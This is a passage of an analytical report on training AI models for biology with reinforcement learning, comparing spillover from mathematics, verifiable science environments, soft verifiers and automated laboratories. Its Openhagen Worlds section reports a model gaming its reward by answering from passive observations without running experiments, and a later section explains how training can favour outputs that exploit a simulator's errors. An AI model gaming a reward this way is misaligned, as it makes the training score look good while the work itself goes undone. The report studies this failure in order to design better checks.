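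On a multiple-choice test, giving a model many attempts at each question can't separate knowledge from luck. The method is meant to test for elicitation, in which training only makes right answers more frequent on questions the model could already answer occasionally. With 16 attempts per GPQA question, Qwen3-14B got at least one right on 91% of questions before mathematics training and 84% after, but blind guessing would achieve about 99%. The lower figure after training probably means that the model repeats the same answer more consistently.

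### Mathematics with a code tool

Chen, Yang and colleagues (2025), in *Can Tool-Integrated Reinforcement Learning Generalize Across Diverse Domains?*, tested tool use more directly. They trained models only on mathematics, letting the models write and run Python programs as they worked, and then tested them on web questions in mathematics, physics, biology, business and philosophy. Accuracy rose in all five subjects. Across all the web questions, the trained 7-billion-parameter model scored 73.6%, against 60.4% for the standard version of the same model without the tool. On GPQA the difference was only 3.2 points.

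When Chen and colleagues gave the standard model the tool without training it, its score on the web questions fell to 52.3%. In training, they rewarded the model for the format of its tool calls as well as for its final answer. Without this two-part reward, the trained model reached only 60.2%, no better than the standard model's original score.

They report 80.8% accuracy on the biology questions and conclude that the model had learned tool-use strategies that don't depend on subject knowledge. But the model also scored 80.8% in philosophy, where few questions have answers that a program can compute, so much of the benefit may come from more orderly reasoning and cleaner answers. The biology questions come from the same web collection as GURU's science domain, so they don't test the analysis of real experimental data, where a code tool ought to help most.

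### How much mathematics gives to other subjects

GURU showed that performance on mathematics and code readily improves with training in other domains. Yang, Liu and colleagues (2026) found in *Transferability for General Reasoning* that training on mathematics and code improves performance in other domains rather little. In one comparison, training on questions about tables raised accuracy on simulation by 14.6 points, while training on mathematics raised it by 5.0.

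Their explanation rests on gradients, the directions in which training pushes a model's weights. If a small step of size $\eta$ follows the gradient $g_i$ of domain $i$, the loss (the quantity that training tries to reduce) on domain $j$ changes by roughly

$$\Delta L_j \approx -\eta \, \langle g_i, g_j \rangle$$

When the two gradients point the same way, their dot product is positive, and a training step for one domain also helps the other. The gradients for mathematics and code aligned weakly with those of every other domain, and sometimes pointed against them. Yang, Liu and colleagues suggest that the models had already seen so much mathematics and code in pretraining that more practice improved those skills but did little for other domains.

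They used this measure to build a curriculum that favors domains where the model is still learning and where training also helps it in the other domains. A 1.7-billion-parameter model that started at 24.2% on GPQA reached 25.8% when trained on mathematics first and the other domains later, 30.0% when the domains were mixed at random, and 31.9% with the new curriculum. Repeated runs varied too much to tell the last two scores apart, but the mathematics-first score is hardly above chance.

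The order in which a model is trained on different subjects can greatly affect its performance. In Yang, Wang and colleagues' experiments, a model trained on science alone scored 38.3% on GPQA. Further training on mathematics lowered its score to 25.4%, while a model trained on mathematics first and science second reached 40.8%. Mixing mathematics, science and logic from the start gave 40.0%, so developers can avoid the loss. These models are small by current standards, and frontier models may forget less, but the results are a reason to doubt that every gain in mathematics also improves biology.

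### When the training mix is secret

If a developer releases a model that is much better at biology than its predecessor, and discloses only that it trained the model heavily on mathematics and code, spillover could explain the improvement. So could better pretraining data, a larger model, or thousands of biology questions in the reinforcement learning, like the ones DeepSeek disclosed for *DeepSeek-R1*. Developers can easily generate such questions from published papers, as *BioAlchemy* does.

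An outsider cannot tell from test scores which explanation is right. Mathematics and biology scores might rise together because training in one helped the other, or because the developer added training in both. Gains concentrated in quantitative questions would fit spillover, but they could also come from a biology environment with many such questions. Signs that training elicited existing abilities don't distinguish the two explanations either, because biology training may also elicit them. *PertMind*, which used rewards from measured cell responses, interprets its gains as a shift toward useful strategies that the model already had. An outsider also cannot use results from small models to estimate the spillover, because the same mathematics data raised one model's science score and lowered another's.

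An ablation, in which the developer removes one ingredient and repeats the training, could separate the causes. The developer would start two runs from the same pretrained model. One would use the full mix, and the other would replace every biology task with the same amount of mathematics and code. With $S_0$ as the biology score before either run,

$$S_{\text{full}} - S_0 = (S_{\text{no bio}} - S_0) + (S_{\text{full}} - S_{\text{no bio}})$$

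The first bracket on the right is the spillover, and the second is the gain from the biology tasks. A further training run on multiple-choice questions from unrelated subjects would show how much of the spillover was only practice with the format. The developer would need to repeat each run a few times because results vary by chance. The biology test would also need to include more than exam questions.

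The share of credit given to each kind of training would still depend on the order in which they are added. Yang, Wang and colleagues' model, for example, rose from about 11% to 40.8% on GPQA after training on mathematics and then science, a gain of 30 points. Mathematics alone supplied about nine of those points, or 30% of the gain. But science alone brought the model to 38.3%, so adding mathematics to it contributed only 2.5 points, or 8%. Both calculations are correct, and they differ because the two kinds of training overlap. A developer would do best to publish the scores from all the runs instead of one percentage.

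Removing the biology is also hard because chemistry, medicine and data-analysis tasks all contain some. Worked solutions from an older model can pass on its general reasoning even when the problems are purely mathematical. This may be why imitating a larger model raised Qwen's GPQA score by 13 or 14 points in two studies. The ablation covers only the later training. Measuring what pretraining contributed would require filtering the pretraining data and retraining the model from scratch.

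Outsiders can run ablations like this on open models, as Huan and colleagues did when they varied only the training method, but not on a frontier model, because they have neither its pretrained weights nor its data. Even a count of the biology tasks in the training mix would help, since a count of zero would rule out those tasks as the source of the gains in biology.

### Which skills transfer can reach

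Training on mathematics and code seems most likely to help biology with data analysis, because it directly exercises the calculation, programming and checking that make up much of the work. *Harmony in Diversity* (2026) describes cases in which solution methods from mathematics carried over to science questions involving equations, unit conversions and numerical estimates, but presents them only as illustrations. Analysing a messy experiment also requires knowing which irregularities matter.

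Transfer can improve recall by making a model better at retrieving and combining what it has read, but it cannot supply a fact that was missing from pretraining. The small changes on HEAD-QA suggest that it does little for questions that depend on recognising the right answer.

Design falls in between. Transfer from mathematics and code may help a model keep track of constraints and notice contradictions in a plan. Better general habits might also fix some of the failures in *LabBench*, where agents often didn't apply what they knew. But those habits would not let a model predict how living material will respond to something nobody has tried.

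Training on mathematics can improve the advice a model gives to the person at the bench, and bad advice was one reason beginners failed in the Active Site trial. It cannot teach the bench work itself, because that skill lies partly in a person's hands or in a robot's control system.

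## Science environments that need no laboratory

Dedicated science environments can supply what training on mathematics and code leaves out, such as new facts and practice with real experimental data. Those that need no laboratory rely on simulators, answer keys from published papers, or programs that check an analysis of existing data.

### Answer keys from published papers

FutureHouse, a non-profit that wants to automate scientific discovery, was among the first to train models this way. In *Aviary*, White describes its environments, which let a language model use a researcher's tools to search the literature or reason about DNA constructs. FutureHouse had small open models attempt such tasks many times, then fine-tuned them on the successful attempts. The resulting agents beat human researchers on two of the eight kinds of task in LAB-Bench, FutureHouse's test of practical biology skills.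 White warns that these agents do not generalise between tasks, so a high score does not show general ability. FutureHouse later trained ether0, a reasoning model for chemistry.

*BioAlchemy* works on a much larger scale, using a language model to turn 77,700 research papers into about 345,000 questions with answers, most of them multiple-choice. Checking an answer costs almost nothing, so nearly all the expense is in writing the questions.

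The project began because earlier training sets do not reflect what biologists now work on. Computational biology accounts for 45% of the biology papers that PubMed, the main index of medical research, listed for 2020 to 2024, but only 0.6% of the biology questions in TextbookReasoning, a training set built from university textbooks. Botany and zoology make up 16% and 12% of that set, but each accounts for less than 1% of recent papers.

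A standard measure of such a mismatch is the total variation distance,

$$\text{TVD} = \frac{1}{2} \sum_j |p_j - q_j|$$

where $p_j$ and $q_j$ are the shares of topic $j$ in the two collections. It is 0 when the mix of topics is identical and 1 when they have none in common. TextbookReasoning is 0.71 from the PubMed mix, and two other popular sets are at 0.55 and 0.48. *BioAlchemy* reduces the distance to 0.21 by repeatedly deleting questions on overrepresented topics, which leaves about 127,000. It stops there because a language model assigned the topic labels, and its errors would hide any smaller difference. Even so, computational biology makes up only 25% of the matched set.

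Training on these questions raised the average score of Qwen3-8B, an eight-billion-parameter model, on five biology benchmarks from 33.70% to 42.82%. That is a gain of 9.12 percentage points, or about 27% in relative terms. The final training run used a larger set of about 150,000 questions with looser topic matching.

| Test | Before | After |
|---|---|---|
| Laboratory protocols | 42.7% | 46.2% |
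| DNA and protein sequences | 8.4% | 22.3% |
| Cloning scenarios | 5.8% | 15.2% |
| Conclusions of medical papers | 69.0% | 68.3% |
| Biology questions in GPQA's hardest subset | 42.6% | 62.1% |

The average weights every test equally, although the GPQA subset has only 19 biology questions. About four more correct answers on that subset account for 3.9 points of the average's 9.1-point gain. Scores on sequences and cloning started below what random guessing would normally earn, so some of the gain may again come from more readable answers. Scores on protocols, the test closest to planning bench work, improved only slightly.

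The benefit of matching the topics is less clear. With the amount of training held fixed, the most closely matched version of the questions produced an average of 41.8%, and three looser versions produced 39.4% to 40.4%. All four matched the topics to some degree, so most of the improvement could come from practising on biology questions of any kind. Training the same model on Nemotron-Science, a set of questions that a language model wrote without drawing on research papers, produced 39.2%. That is about a point below the result for a comparable sample from *BioAlchemy*, and the margins of error overlap.

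Still, Qwen3-8B was already a reasoning model, so these gains came on top of whatever training on mathematics and code had contributed. This is modest evidence that dedicated questions can improve a model beyond what spillover provides. The evidence would be stronger if a second copy had been trained for as long on more mathematics for comparison.

An answer key contains errors when the language model misreads a paper or the paper itself is wrong. Both produce the harmful kind of error that Zhu and Kang found in mathematics data.

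### Programs that check an analysis

Answer keys suit questions with one short answer. Data analysis may produce a table, a plot or a fitted model, so the verifier has to examine the output of the AI model's program.

*D3-Gym* (Moussa, Li and colleagues, 2026) contains 565 environments of this sort, built from 239 public code repositories in bioinformatics, chemistry, geography and psychology. Each includes the original data, a working solution and a script that checks whether a new solution is acceptable. Software projects often come with reusable tests, but scientific code rarely does, so a language model wrote the scripts. It first planned what to measure and how much error to allow, then turned the plan into code. Each task cost about $3. Doctoral students took 175 hours to write and check scripts for 50 tasks by hand.

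Moussa and colleagues used the handwritten scripts to test the automatic ones on 424 solutions from frontier models. The automatic scripts accepted 66.1% of the right solutions and rejected 91.0% of the wrong ones. Those rates imply the following counts:

| | Automatic script passes it | Automatic script fails it |
|---|---|---|
| Right, by the handwritten script | 39 | 20 |
| Wrong, by the handwritten script | 33 | 332 |

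The two kinds of script agreed on 87.5% of solutions, but only 54% of the solutions that passed were right (39 of 72), because wrong solutions were much more common overall. A script that rejected every solution would have reached 86% agreement. Scripts from a simpler method, in which the language model wrote the check in one step, rejected every solution.

Training can still benefit from such a check, since a correct solution is about seven times as likely to pass as a wrong one. Moussa and colleagues had a 32-billion-parameter model attempt the tasks, then fine-tuned it on the 2,153 attempts that passed, without reinforcement learning. Its success rate on a separate benchmark of scientific data analysis rose from 14.7% to 18.9%. With three tries per task, the rate rose from 19.6% to 27.4%. Some of the 2,153 examples were probably wrong, and better scripts might have produced a larger gain.

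Geng, Huang and colleagues (2026), in *ScienceIDE*, rely more heavily on experts. They turned 27 scientific codebases into 64 environments with 2,812 tasks. Nearly all the tasks ask an agent to repair a defect planted in working scientific code or to rewrite a missing part. The verifier compiles the result, runs the code and, in the simplest case, compares each output $c$ with a reference value $r$:

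$$|c - r| \le a + \rho |r|$$

Experts choose the tolerances $a$ and $\rho$ so that the check allows harmless rounding differences but catches real faults. The reward for a partial repair is the fraction of the broken code's missing score that it recovers. If the broken code scores 0.6 and the repaired code 0.8, the reward is $(0.8 - 0.6)/(1 - 0.6) = 0.5$.

Geng and colleagues then used these rewards to train a four-billion-parameter model with reinforcement learning, in separate runs on a plasma physics solver and a model of ocean chemistry and biology. After 30 steps, the average reward on held-out tasks had risen from 0.36 to 0.86 for the plasma solver and from 0.29 to 0.57 for the ocean model. These averages covered only 14 and 21 tasks, respectively, all from the codebase used in training, and the instructions specified which line was broken. A typical step took 54 minutes, so 30 steps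 would take a little over a day, about as long as one quick experiment on living cells.

One of their runs collapsed even though the checks were accurate. Any attempt that ran out of its budget scored zero, even if it was heading towards a good repair. The longest attempts were often at the hardest repairs, so training discouraged the work those repairs needed. The model began to write shorter turns, used up its allowance of turns more often, and ended with a lower reward than it started with. Geng and colleagues solved this by leaving unfinished attempts out of the update but still counting their scores in the group average. They have not yet tested whether a model can cheat the checks.

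Little of this material is biology. The *ScienceIDE* codebases come mainly from physics and geoscience. *SciAgentGym* (Shen, Yang and colleagues, 2026) gives agents 1,780 scientific software tools, but only 32 of its 259 test tasks are in the life sciences.

LatchBio, which makes data-analysis software for biologists, built SpatialBench to evaluate agents on data that show where in a tissue each gene is active. *Verifiable Environments for AI in Biology* (Workman, 2026), a talk by the company's co-founder, describes the benchmark's 146 tasks. Each task starts from data at an intermediate stage of an analysis, and a short deterministic program grades the agent's next result. The same format could supply training rewards.

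A deterministic grader can still be wrong. One task asked for the correlation between two kinds of activity in neighbouring cells but did not specify which genes indicated each activity, how to normalise the measurements or how close cells had to be to count as neighbours. Each choice can change the correlation, so the grader could reject a sound analysis because the analyst chose differently. LatchBio had scientists attempt the tasks in two rounds, then published a verified set of 115 that an independent expert could pass, leaving out about a fifth of the original tasks.

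LatchBio also made longer tasks that require a full analysis ending in a scientific conclusion. Each took three people about a week to build. A model that fails such a task isn't told which step went wrong, so the company tried giving credit for intermediate results. These partial scores correlated only loosely with final success, and Workman does not yet consider them good enough for reinforcement learning.

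The expense of these environments therefore lies in deciding what counts as a right answer. A $3 script and a task that takes three person-weeks to build are both cheap to run a million times, but they differ in how much a developer can trust the grading. For open-ended biological analysis, trustworthy grading still seems to depend on expert labour.

### A predictive model as the judge

A soft verifier can score a model's answer when no recorded answer exists. In *rbio1*, Istrate, Milletari and colleagues used one to train a three-billion-parameter language model at the Chan Zuckerberg Initiative, a philanthropic organisation. Every question asks whether turning down gene A in a certain type of cell will change the activity of gene B.

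In the main experiments, the soft verifier is a small neural network that Istrate and colleagues fitted to laboratory results from three cell types and used to predict results in a fourth. The reward for an answer is the probability the network assigns to it. For example, if the network predicts a change with 80% probability, "yes" earns 0.8 and "no" earns 0.2. If three of four attempts answer yes, the mean reward is 0.65 and the standard deviation is about 0.26. GRPO then gives each yes an advantage of +0.58 and the no an advantage of −1.73.

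This calculation removes the effect of the network's confidence. If the network had predicted a change with only 55% probability, the rewards would have been 0.55 and 0.45, but dividing by the standard deviation would again give +0.58 and −1.73, so a prediction barely better than a coin toss changes the model as much as a confident one. Smaller rewards for formatting and for naming the genes can dilute this effect, but only when they differ between attempts. Recipes that skip the division, as *BioAlchemy* does, preserve the difference in confidence. The advantages would then be +0.15 and −0.45 for the confident prediction, and +0.025 and −0.075 for the 55% one.

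Istrate and colleagues report F1 scores, which combine the share of real changes that the model finds with the share of its predicted changes that are real. The starting model scored 0.23 and did little better than chance at telling changes from non-changes. Training with the soft verifier raised the score to 0.67, and training with real experimental results instead raised it to 0.75. With an added instruction to reason step by step, the two trained models scored 0.71 and 0.79. The comparison somewhat favors the model trained on experimental results, because its training data covered all four cell types, including the one used in each test.

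Training took ten days on eight high-end graphics processors and needed no new experiments. But the small network learned from earlier experiments, so the method extends existing laboratory data to new cases rather than replacing it. The tests also cover only one narrow kind of prediction, which is far from designing an experiment or explaining why one failed.

### Simulated worlds with a known truth

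The designer of a simulated world decides what is true in it, so a verifier can check answers about that world without error. *Openhagen Worlds* (Lorup, 2026) presents 27 families of such worlds. They include reasoning puzzles and simulators of physics and chemistry, but no simulator of living things. An agent runs experiments within a budget and then commits to an answer, which is scored 1 or 0. In one of the easiest levels, the agent must find the one contaminated sample among 32 using only five tests, each of which can pool any of the samples. Testing half of the remaining samples each time always works, because $2^5 = 32$.

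An agent might still score well without reasoning, so every difficulty level is tested on 64 trial instances. A scripted reasoner that tracks the explanations that fit the evidence must solve at least 75% of them. The strongest plausible strategy that skips the reasoning may solve at most 25%, and each shortcut on a prepared list at most 35%. A level that passes is therefore solvable and rewards more than habit or luck.

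The gate reduces reward hacking but does not prevent it. In one family, the agent is supposed to intervene in a system to find out what causes what. After training, a nine-billion-parameter model solved only 14% of these tasks, up from 11%, and on one type of question it had mostly stopped intervening. It answered 19 of 24 such questions from passive observations alone, compared with 5 of 23 before training. This shortcut works only 7–16% of the time, well under the gate's limit, but the model's own success rate was no higher. The best option for a weak model can therefore be a shortcut that would not help a stronger one. Lorup recommends also checking that the agent ran the relevant experiment before using an attempt for training.

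The largest gain comes from two laboratory-themed families that Lorup built in the same way but did not put through the gate. In a replication world, the agent receives a claim about a treatment, a table of simulated results, a record of quality problems and a budget. It analyses the data, designs a repeat experiment and decides whether the claim holds. The verifier recomputes each cited analysis and checks that the decision follows from the laboratory's stated rules. The task mentions animals and cell cultures, but it tests experimental statistics.

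Lorup trained the nine-billion-parameter model for 16 updates, each on 24 new replication worlds with eight attempts per world. This took 9.4 hours on one processor. The model's success on 30 held-out replication worlds rose from 0.221 to 0.721.

| Test | Before | After 16 updates |
|---|---|---|
| Held-out replication worlds | 22.1% | 72.1% |
| Worlds about comparing measurement methods (no training) | 14.1% | 12.5% |
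| Broader benchmark of laboratory data analysis | 50.1% | 60.5% |
| Questions with real data, out of seven | 6 | 4 |
| Workflows based on published replication experiments | 44.7% | 45.4% |

The model became much better at the kind of problem it had practised. The second row shows no transfer to a different laboratory task, although a separate run that included such tasks improved on them, from 14% to 33%. The score on the broader benchmark rose because the model gave usable answers to more of the questions, 98% compared with 81% before. On questions that both versions answered, accuracy stayed at about 64%.

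The fourth row shows that the trained model broke a limit set before the run. Lorup had registered several limits on how much worse the model could get at other things, and this one allowed it to lose at most one real-data question, but it lost two. With seven questions, that could easily be chance, and a version saved after 12 updates still solved six and did better on the workflows (59%). But the real-data tests are the ones that bear on actual laboratory work, and they show no dependable gain. All of these results come from a single training run by a company that licenses its environments. Lorup has not yet opened the results of the main planned test, which uses a larger locked set of workflows built from real data.

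### Learning the stand-in's mistakes

The main objection to soft verifiers and simulators is that a model trained on a stand-in for reality also learns the stand-in's errors. Suppose a simulator answers yes/no questions about whether a change to a bread recipe makes the dough rise faster. Its makers fitted it to wheat, so it is right on all 90 questions about wheat and wrong on all 10 about rye. A model that starts out 60% right on both kinds and trains until it always agrees with the simulator will end up right on every wheat question and wrong on every rye question.

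| | Before training | After training |
|---|---|---|
| Right about wheat | 60% | 100% |
| Right about rye | 60% | 0% |
| Right overall | 60% | 90% |
| Score from the simulator | 58% | 100% |

The model has become much better at baking overall but hopeless at rye, and the training score doesn't show the problem with rye. Random errors in 10% of verdicts would have done less harm, because right answers would still score higher on average on every question.

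Consistent errors are worse still when the model writes recipes instead of answering questions. Training then favors whatever scores highest, including recipes that score highly only because the simulator is wrong. Suppose 1% of the recipes the model might write contain enough rye that the simulator wrongly rates them above every good recipe. The chance that the model writes at least one of these in 100 attempts is $1 - 0.99^{100}$, or about 63%, and in 500 attempts it is over 99%. Once one appears, it earns the top reward, and training makes such recipes more common. A simulator that is right about 99% of recipes could therefore train a model to write mostly bad ones, even if the model has no intention to cheat.

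An imperfect simulator seems good enough to train a weak model, as long as it is more accurate than the model. The language model in *rbio1* started near chance, so it had much to gain. The benefit shrinks as the model approaches the simulator's accuracy, and frontier models start from a higher level. A model might surpass the simulator if the simulator's errors follow no pattern that the model can learn. The main results in *rbio1* do not include the score of the small network used as the simulator, so they cannot show whether this happened.

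Developers can also mix in real results. When Istrate and colleagues trained on a fifth of the data, the soft verifier alone gave an F1 score of 0.59, real results alone gave 0.58, and a mixture gave 0.65. The difference is not much larger than the uncertainty in the scores, and some of it may come from variety, because the two sources covered different questions. In another of their experiments, training first on a database of existing knowledge about genes and then on real results worked better than the reverse. That order makes sense, because the real results are more accurate and can correct errors learned from the database.

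Skipping questions where the verifier's uncertainty is high would also help. In the bread example, leaving out rye questions would keep the model at 60% on them instead of driving it to zero. But a simulator fitted only to wheat may assign the same confidence to its rye predictions. Its makers would need some rye results to check whether that confidence is justified, and they could then use those results to improve the simulator.

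The worlds in *Openhagen Worlds* suggest a different answer, which is to vary the rules. If every simulated bakery had its own rules about flour, memorising one set would be useless in the next, and the model would have to learn how to run test bakes and interpret them. A method learned this way might carry over to real bakeries even if none of the simulated rules were accurate. This is the most promising answer in principle, because it doesn't need a correct simulator of biology. However, the method must still transfer from simulated to real problems, and the results on real data don't yet show that it does.

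The objection is strongest for designs unlike any that researchers have tested. The soft verifier may be wrong about these designs, and no amount of computing will reveal the error, because nobody has measurements to check it against. Data analysis uses real measurements, and its main risk is a badly written check, which experts can find by attempting the task themselves.

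## Automated laboratories as a source of reward

An automated laboratory can test designs that no recorded measurement covers, but its results train the model only when they serve as a laboratory reward. In closed-loop experimentation, the results only help the model choose its next experiments.

A closed-loop project may produce a better recipe, but it leaves the model unchanged. Training on a laboratory reward changes the model itself, so everyone who uses the new version gets whatever skill it gained. The argument for a training brake therefore concerns laboratory rewards. Closed-loop projects are still relevant because they show how fast a laboratory can return results to a model, and because a developer can save those results and train on them later.

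| Project | Field | Where the results go | Type |
|---|---|---|---|
| OpenAI and Red Queen Bio, a biosecurity start-up | Biology | Into the next prompt | Closed loop |
| OpenAI and Ginkgo Bioworks, a laboratory automation company | Biology | Back to the model as a data file | Closed loop |
| Google's laboratory agents | Biology and materials | Back to the agent, which revises its plan | Closed loop as described; any change to the weights is unclear |
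| Leash Biosciences, a start-up | Drug molecules | Into training environments as stored answers | Recorded data |
| Periodic Labs, a start-up | Physical sciences | Into training, the company says | Claimed laboratory reward |
| Lila Sciences, a start-up | Biology, chemistry and materials | Into training, the company says | Claimed laboratory reward |

### Six rounds at Ginkgo Bioworks

Smith, Wong and colleagues describe the largest of the biology projects in *Using a GPT-5-driven autonomous lab to optimize the cost and titer*. They connected OpenAI's GPT-5 to Ginkgo's robots in Boston and asked it to lower the cost of cell-free protein synthesis, which makes proteins in a mixture of cell machinery and chemicals without living cells. The test protein glows green, so an instrument can measure the yield quickly.

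In each round, GPT-5 designed plates of up to 78 mixtures, with four copies of each. A program rejected designs that the robots could not carry out. The robots then dispensed the ingredients, left the reactions to run for about 20 hours and measured the glow. GPT-5 analysed the yields and designed the next round. According to Scientific American's *AI-designed experiments run by robots hint at a new approach to biology*, the model's part took about an hour per round.

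OpenAI's *GPT‑5 lowers the cost of cell-free protein synthesis* (2026) reports testing more than 36,000 mixtures on 580 plates, in six rounds over six months. Smith and colleagues attribute 480 of those plates and 29,527 of the mixtures to GPT-5's designs. The cheapest mixture made the protein for $422 a gram, 40% less than the record of $698 reported by Michael Jewett's laboratory at Stanford. That difference doesn't measure how much GPT-5 improved on its own first attempt. The $422 figure comes from people retesting the best mixtures by hand in small tubes.

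Staff did much of the other work too. They chose the problem and the objective, wrote the robots' instructions, and prepared and loaded the materials. When early results varied too much, they reformulated some ingredients so the robots could dispense them accurately. They also bought many of the extra ingredients that GPT-5 suggested.

The biggest improvement came in the fourth round, after GPT-5 got internet access, a computer, analysis software and Jewett's paper, and Ginkgo's staff introduced a better DNA template and a better cell extract. Because these changes came together, nobody can tell how much of the gain came from the model. Buntz (2026) reports in *A team of scientists and GPT-5 beat a protein cost benchmark* that Jewett considers the winning recipe “broadly similar” to his own. But GPT-5 had proposed the cheaper class of ingredient behind Jewett's result before it saw his paper.

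In the first three rounds, a second language model, acting as a senior scientist, scored GPT-5's designs, and the team used the scores to decide which designs to run. Top mixtures came from both high-scoring and low-scoring designs, and costs kept falling in later rounds when the team chose designs at random. Smith and colleagues don't consider this conclusive, but it suggests that the second model's scores added little, which bears on whether a model could replace the laboratory as a judge.

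They describe the amount of data as "sufficient to support reinforcement learning". This claim is about what a laboratory like Ginkgo's could do. In the project itself, GPT-5 received the results as input, and the six rounds of improvement needed no change to its weights.

### When the laboratory gets it wrong

A laboratory reward is only as reliable as the measurement behind it, and OpenAI's earlier project with Red Queen Bio shows what can go wrong when each design is tested only once. In *Measuring AI’s capability to accelerate biological research in the wet lab* (2025), GPT-5 proposed changes to a routine laboratory procedure, human scientists tested them, and the best results were added to the next prompt, which was otherwise fixed. Each cycle took one or two days. Five rounds covering 44 variants improved one step of the procedure 2.6-fold. A single round of 13 variants improved another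 step 36-fold, so most of the combined 79-fold gain did not come from repeated feedback.

Scientists measured each variant once in the first screen. When they retested the eight best from the five rounds, many showed smaller effects, although the strongest held up. Smaller effects are expected on retesting when variants are chosen for their high scores in noisy measurements. Suppose all 44 variants were equally good and single measurements had a standard deviation of 20%. The highest of 44 measurements would average about 2.2 standard deviations above the mean, so the apparent winner would look about 44% better than average. Averaging four copies of each variant, as Ginkgo did, would halve that to 22%. A training algorithm that rewarded the highest single measurements would therefore partly reward measurement error.

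Errors do less harm when they affect every attempt equally. Red Queen Bio also had a robot carry out one of GPT-5's variants of the standard procedure. The robot's absolute yield was about a tenth of what people achieved, but its improvement over the standard procedure was nearly the same, at 2.13-fold compared with 2.39-fold for people. GRPO compares attempts at the same problem with one another, so a loss that shrinks every result in the group by the same factor cancels out. It would not cancel if half of the group ran on a day when yields were lower.

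Consistent errors in what the instrument measures are harder to deal with. Google's agents ran into one in a project that Google Research's *Grounding AI agents in biological reality* presents as fast closed-loop molecular design. Google says the agents eventually found molecules that bind tightly to cancer targets. According to 张's *AI智能体自主完成湿实验室闭环测试* (2026), a Chinese news report on the work, the system at one point seemed to have found molecules that recognised a protein better, but a control experiment showed that they did not recognise it at all. The agent changed its design rules, and the next round went better. If a training run had used the first signal as its reward, the model would have become more likely to design useless molecules.

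张 describes the agent as revising its strategy between rounds and does not mention retraining, so the project looks like closed-loop experimentation. Software maintains a model of the bench, including the robot arm's position and the liquid in each well, and checks every plan against it before the robot moves. Researchers still review the molecules, check the plans and supervise the robots. Schmidgall and colleagues had earlier connected Google's Co-Scientist agent to a partly automated reactor (*Accelerating Scientific Research with Gemini in the Real-World*, 2026), and the agent designed a safer way to make a layered material. The product shared key structural features with the intended material, which is promising but falls short of a match.

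Even a correct measurement may be a poor guide to the real goal. Ginkgo's robots screened mixtures in small wells, where less oxygen reaches the reaction than in a tube. The mixture that was cheapest in tubes, at $422 a gram, yielded 0.29 grams per litre in the wells. Another mixture cost $430 a gram in tubes but yielded 0.72 grams per litre in the wells. A model rewarded for yield in the wells would have learned to strongly prefer the second mixture, although the two cost nearly the same in tubes.

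Software that interprets the measurements can also be wrong. In 2023, the A-Lab, a robotic materials laboratory in Berkeley, reported making dozens of new materials within days. Sisson (2026), in *Autonomous labs are running science experiments 24/7*, recounts how outside researchers questioned whether the materials were new and whether the data supported the claims, and the journal later corrected the paper. A model training on those results would have been rewarded for the doubtful successes long before anyone questioned them.

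### How many updates six rounds allow

DeepSeek-R1-Zero trained on 512 scored attempts per step, so Ginkgo's 36,000 laboratory results would be enough for about 70 such steps. But the results arrived in six batches, so a model that trained on each batch before designing the next would have received only about six updates based on fresh results, compared with 10,400 for DeepSeek-R1-Zero.

A developer could divide each batch of 6,000 into a dozen smaller updates, but every update after the first would use designs from an outdated version of the model. Larger batches reduce noise, but they cannot replace additional rounds. If a model would produce a good design only after training on the third round's results, adding robots to the third round would not get that design tested.

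The number of rounds in a project of length $T$ is

$$N = \frac{T}{t_{\text{design}} + t_{\text{experiment}} + t_{\text{handling}}}$$

At Ginkgo, a round took 30 days on average. Design took about an hour and the reactions about 20 hours, so the biology would have allowed roughly one round a day. The other 29 days went into preparing materials, running plates in turn and improving the process. The last three rounds took about 20 days each.

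The table shows how the numbers would change over six months, with the laboratory's capacity at about 200 mixtures a day unless stated otherwise. The numbers are illustrative and exclude any extra delay caused by people or robots.

| Arrangement | Rounds in six months | Mixtures per round |
|---|---|---|
| As at Ginkgo | 6 | 6,000 |
| A new round every day | 180 | 200 |
| A new round every day, ten times the capacity | 180 | 2,000 |
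| One-hour reactions and one hour for design | 2,160 | 17 |

More robots let a laboratory test more attempts in each round, and faster experiments let it run more rounds. In the last row, the reactions no longer limit training, but the laboratory can test only 17 mixtures at a time, about enough for one group of attempts at one question.

Lorup's small model became much better at simulated replication studies after only 16 updates of 192 attempts each. At 200 results a day, a laboratory with Ginkgo's capacity could test that many attempts in 16 days. The claim that such a laboratory could support reinforcement learning is therefore reasonable for a narrow skill, and waiting for its results would do little to slow the training.

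However, Lorup's attempts covered 24 different problems per update, while GPT-5's mixtures were all attempts at one problem. A model rewarded on 36,000 variations of one recipe would probably learn a lot about the recipe and much less about designing experiments. When Smith and colleagues used one of their best mixtures to make 12 other proteins, it made six of them in amounts visible on a standard test. Training a general skill would require many problems, and for each one people would have to choose a measurement, obtain materials and write instructions for the robots. The work of adding problems may limit training more than the number of tests the laboratory can run.

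The Ginkgo task was also favourable. Joy Jiao, who leads life sciences research at OpenAI, told Scientific American that designing the best experiment is a “hard-hard problem”, because good answers are difficult both to produce and to verify. The team chose a glowing protein because it made the results easier to verify. OpenAI likewise chose the Red Queen Bio procedure partly for its short cycles and clear measure of success.

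### Shortening the wait

A developer can keep training the model while experiments run by staggering the batches. If the laboratory started a new batch every hour and each cycle took 21 hours, results would arrive every hour, but each update would use designs from a model about 21 updates out of date. The effect of this lag on training depends on how much each update changes the model, and none of the laboratory projects has tested that effect.

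Reusing old results removes the wait for new ones. Leash Biosciences says it has made 6.3 million molecules, tested them against nearly 1,000 proteins and collected more than 44 billion measurements. That would be about seven measurements for each molecule-protein pair. In October 2026, the company released Minos, a set of environments in which an agent chooses experiments and receives the stored results. According to *ИИ-учёных будут обучать на 44 млрд результатов реальных экспериментов* (2026), a Russian news report, agents completed about 100,000 independent sequences of experiments in the first six weeks. Ginkgo's robots would have needed well over a year to test about 100,000 single mixtures.

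The agents often chose unpromising experiments and did not always change course when results contradicted their predictions. R&D World's *NVIDIA Announces BioNeMo Agent Toolkit with traction from nearly 50 partners* describes a preprint that found the same weakness. Across more than 25,000 runs in eight fields, agents ignored evidence they had already gathered in 68% of cases. This limits closed-loop experimentation, since results help only if the model uses them. Training could correct the weakness, and stored results seem good enough for this, because a model can learn to take evidence into account even when the evidence isn't new. Minos, like *PertMind*, relies on recorded data, so it belongs with the environments that need no laboratory.

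Faster measurements help most in experiments where nothing has to grow. Lila's staff say they rebuilt one test of how materials absorb gas to run about 2,500 times faster, which would cut a day-long measurement to about 35 seconds. But Lila's chief technology officer, Andy Beam, concedes in the Latent Space podcast interview *The Lab of the Future Should Feel Like a Data Center* that there is no way to speed up the ribosome, the part of a cell that makes proteins.

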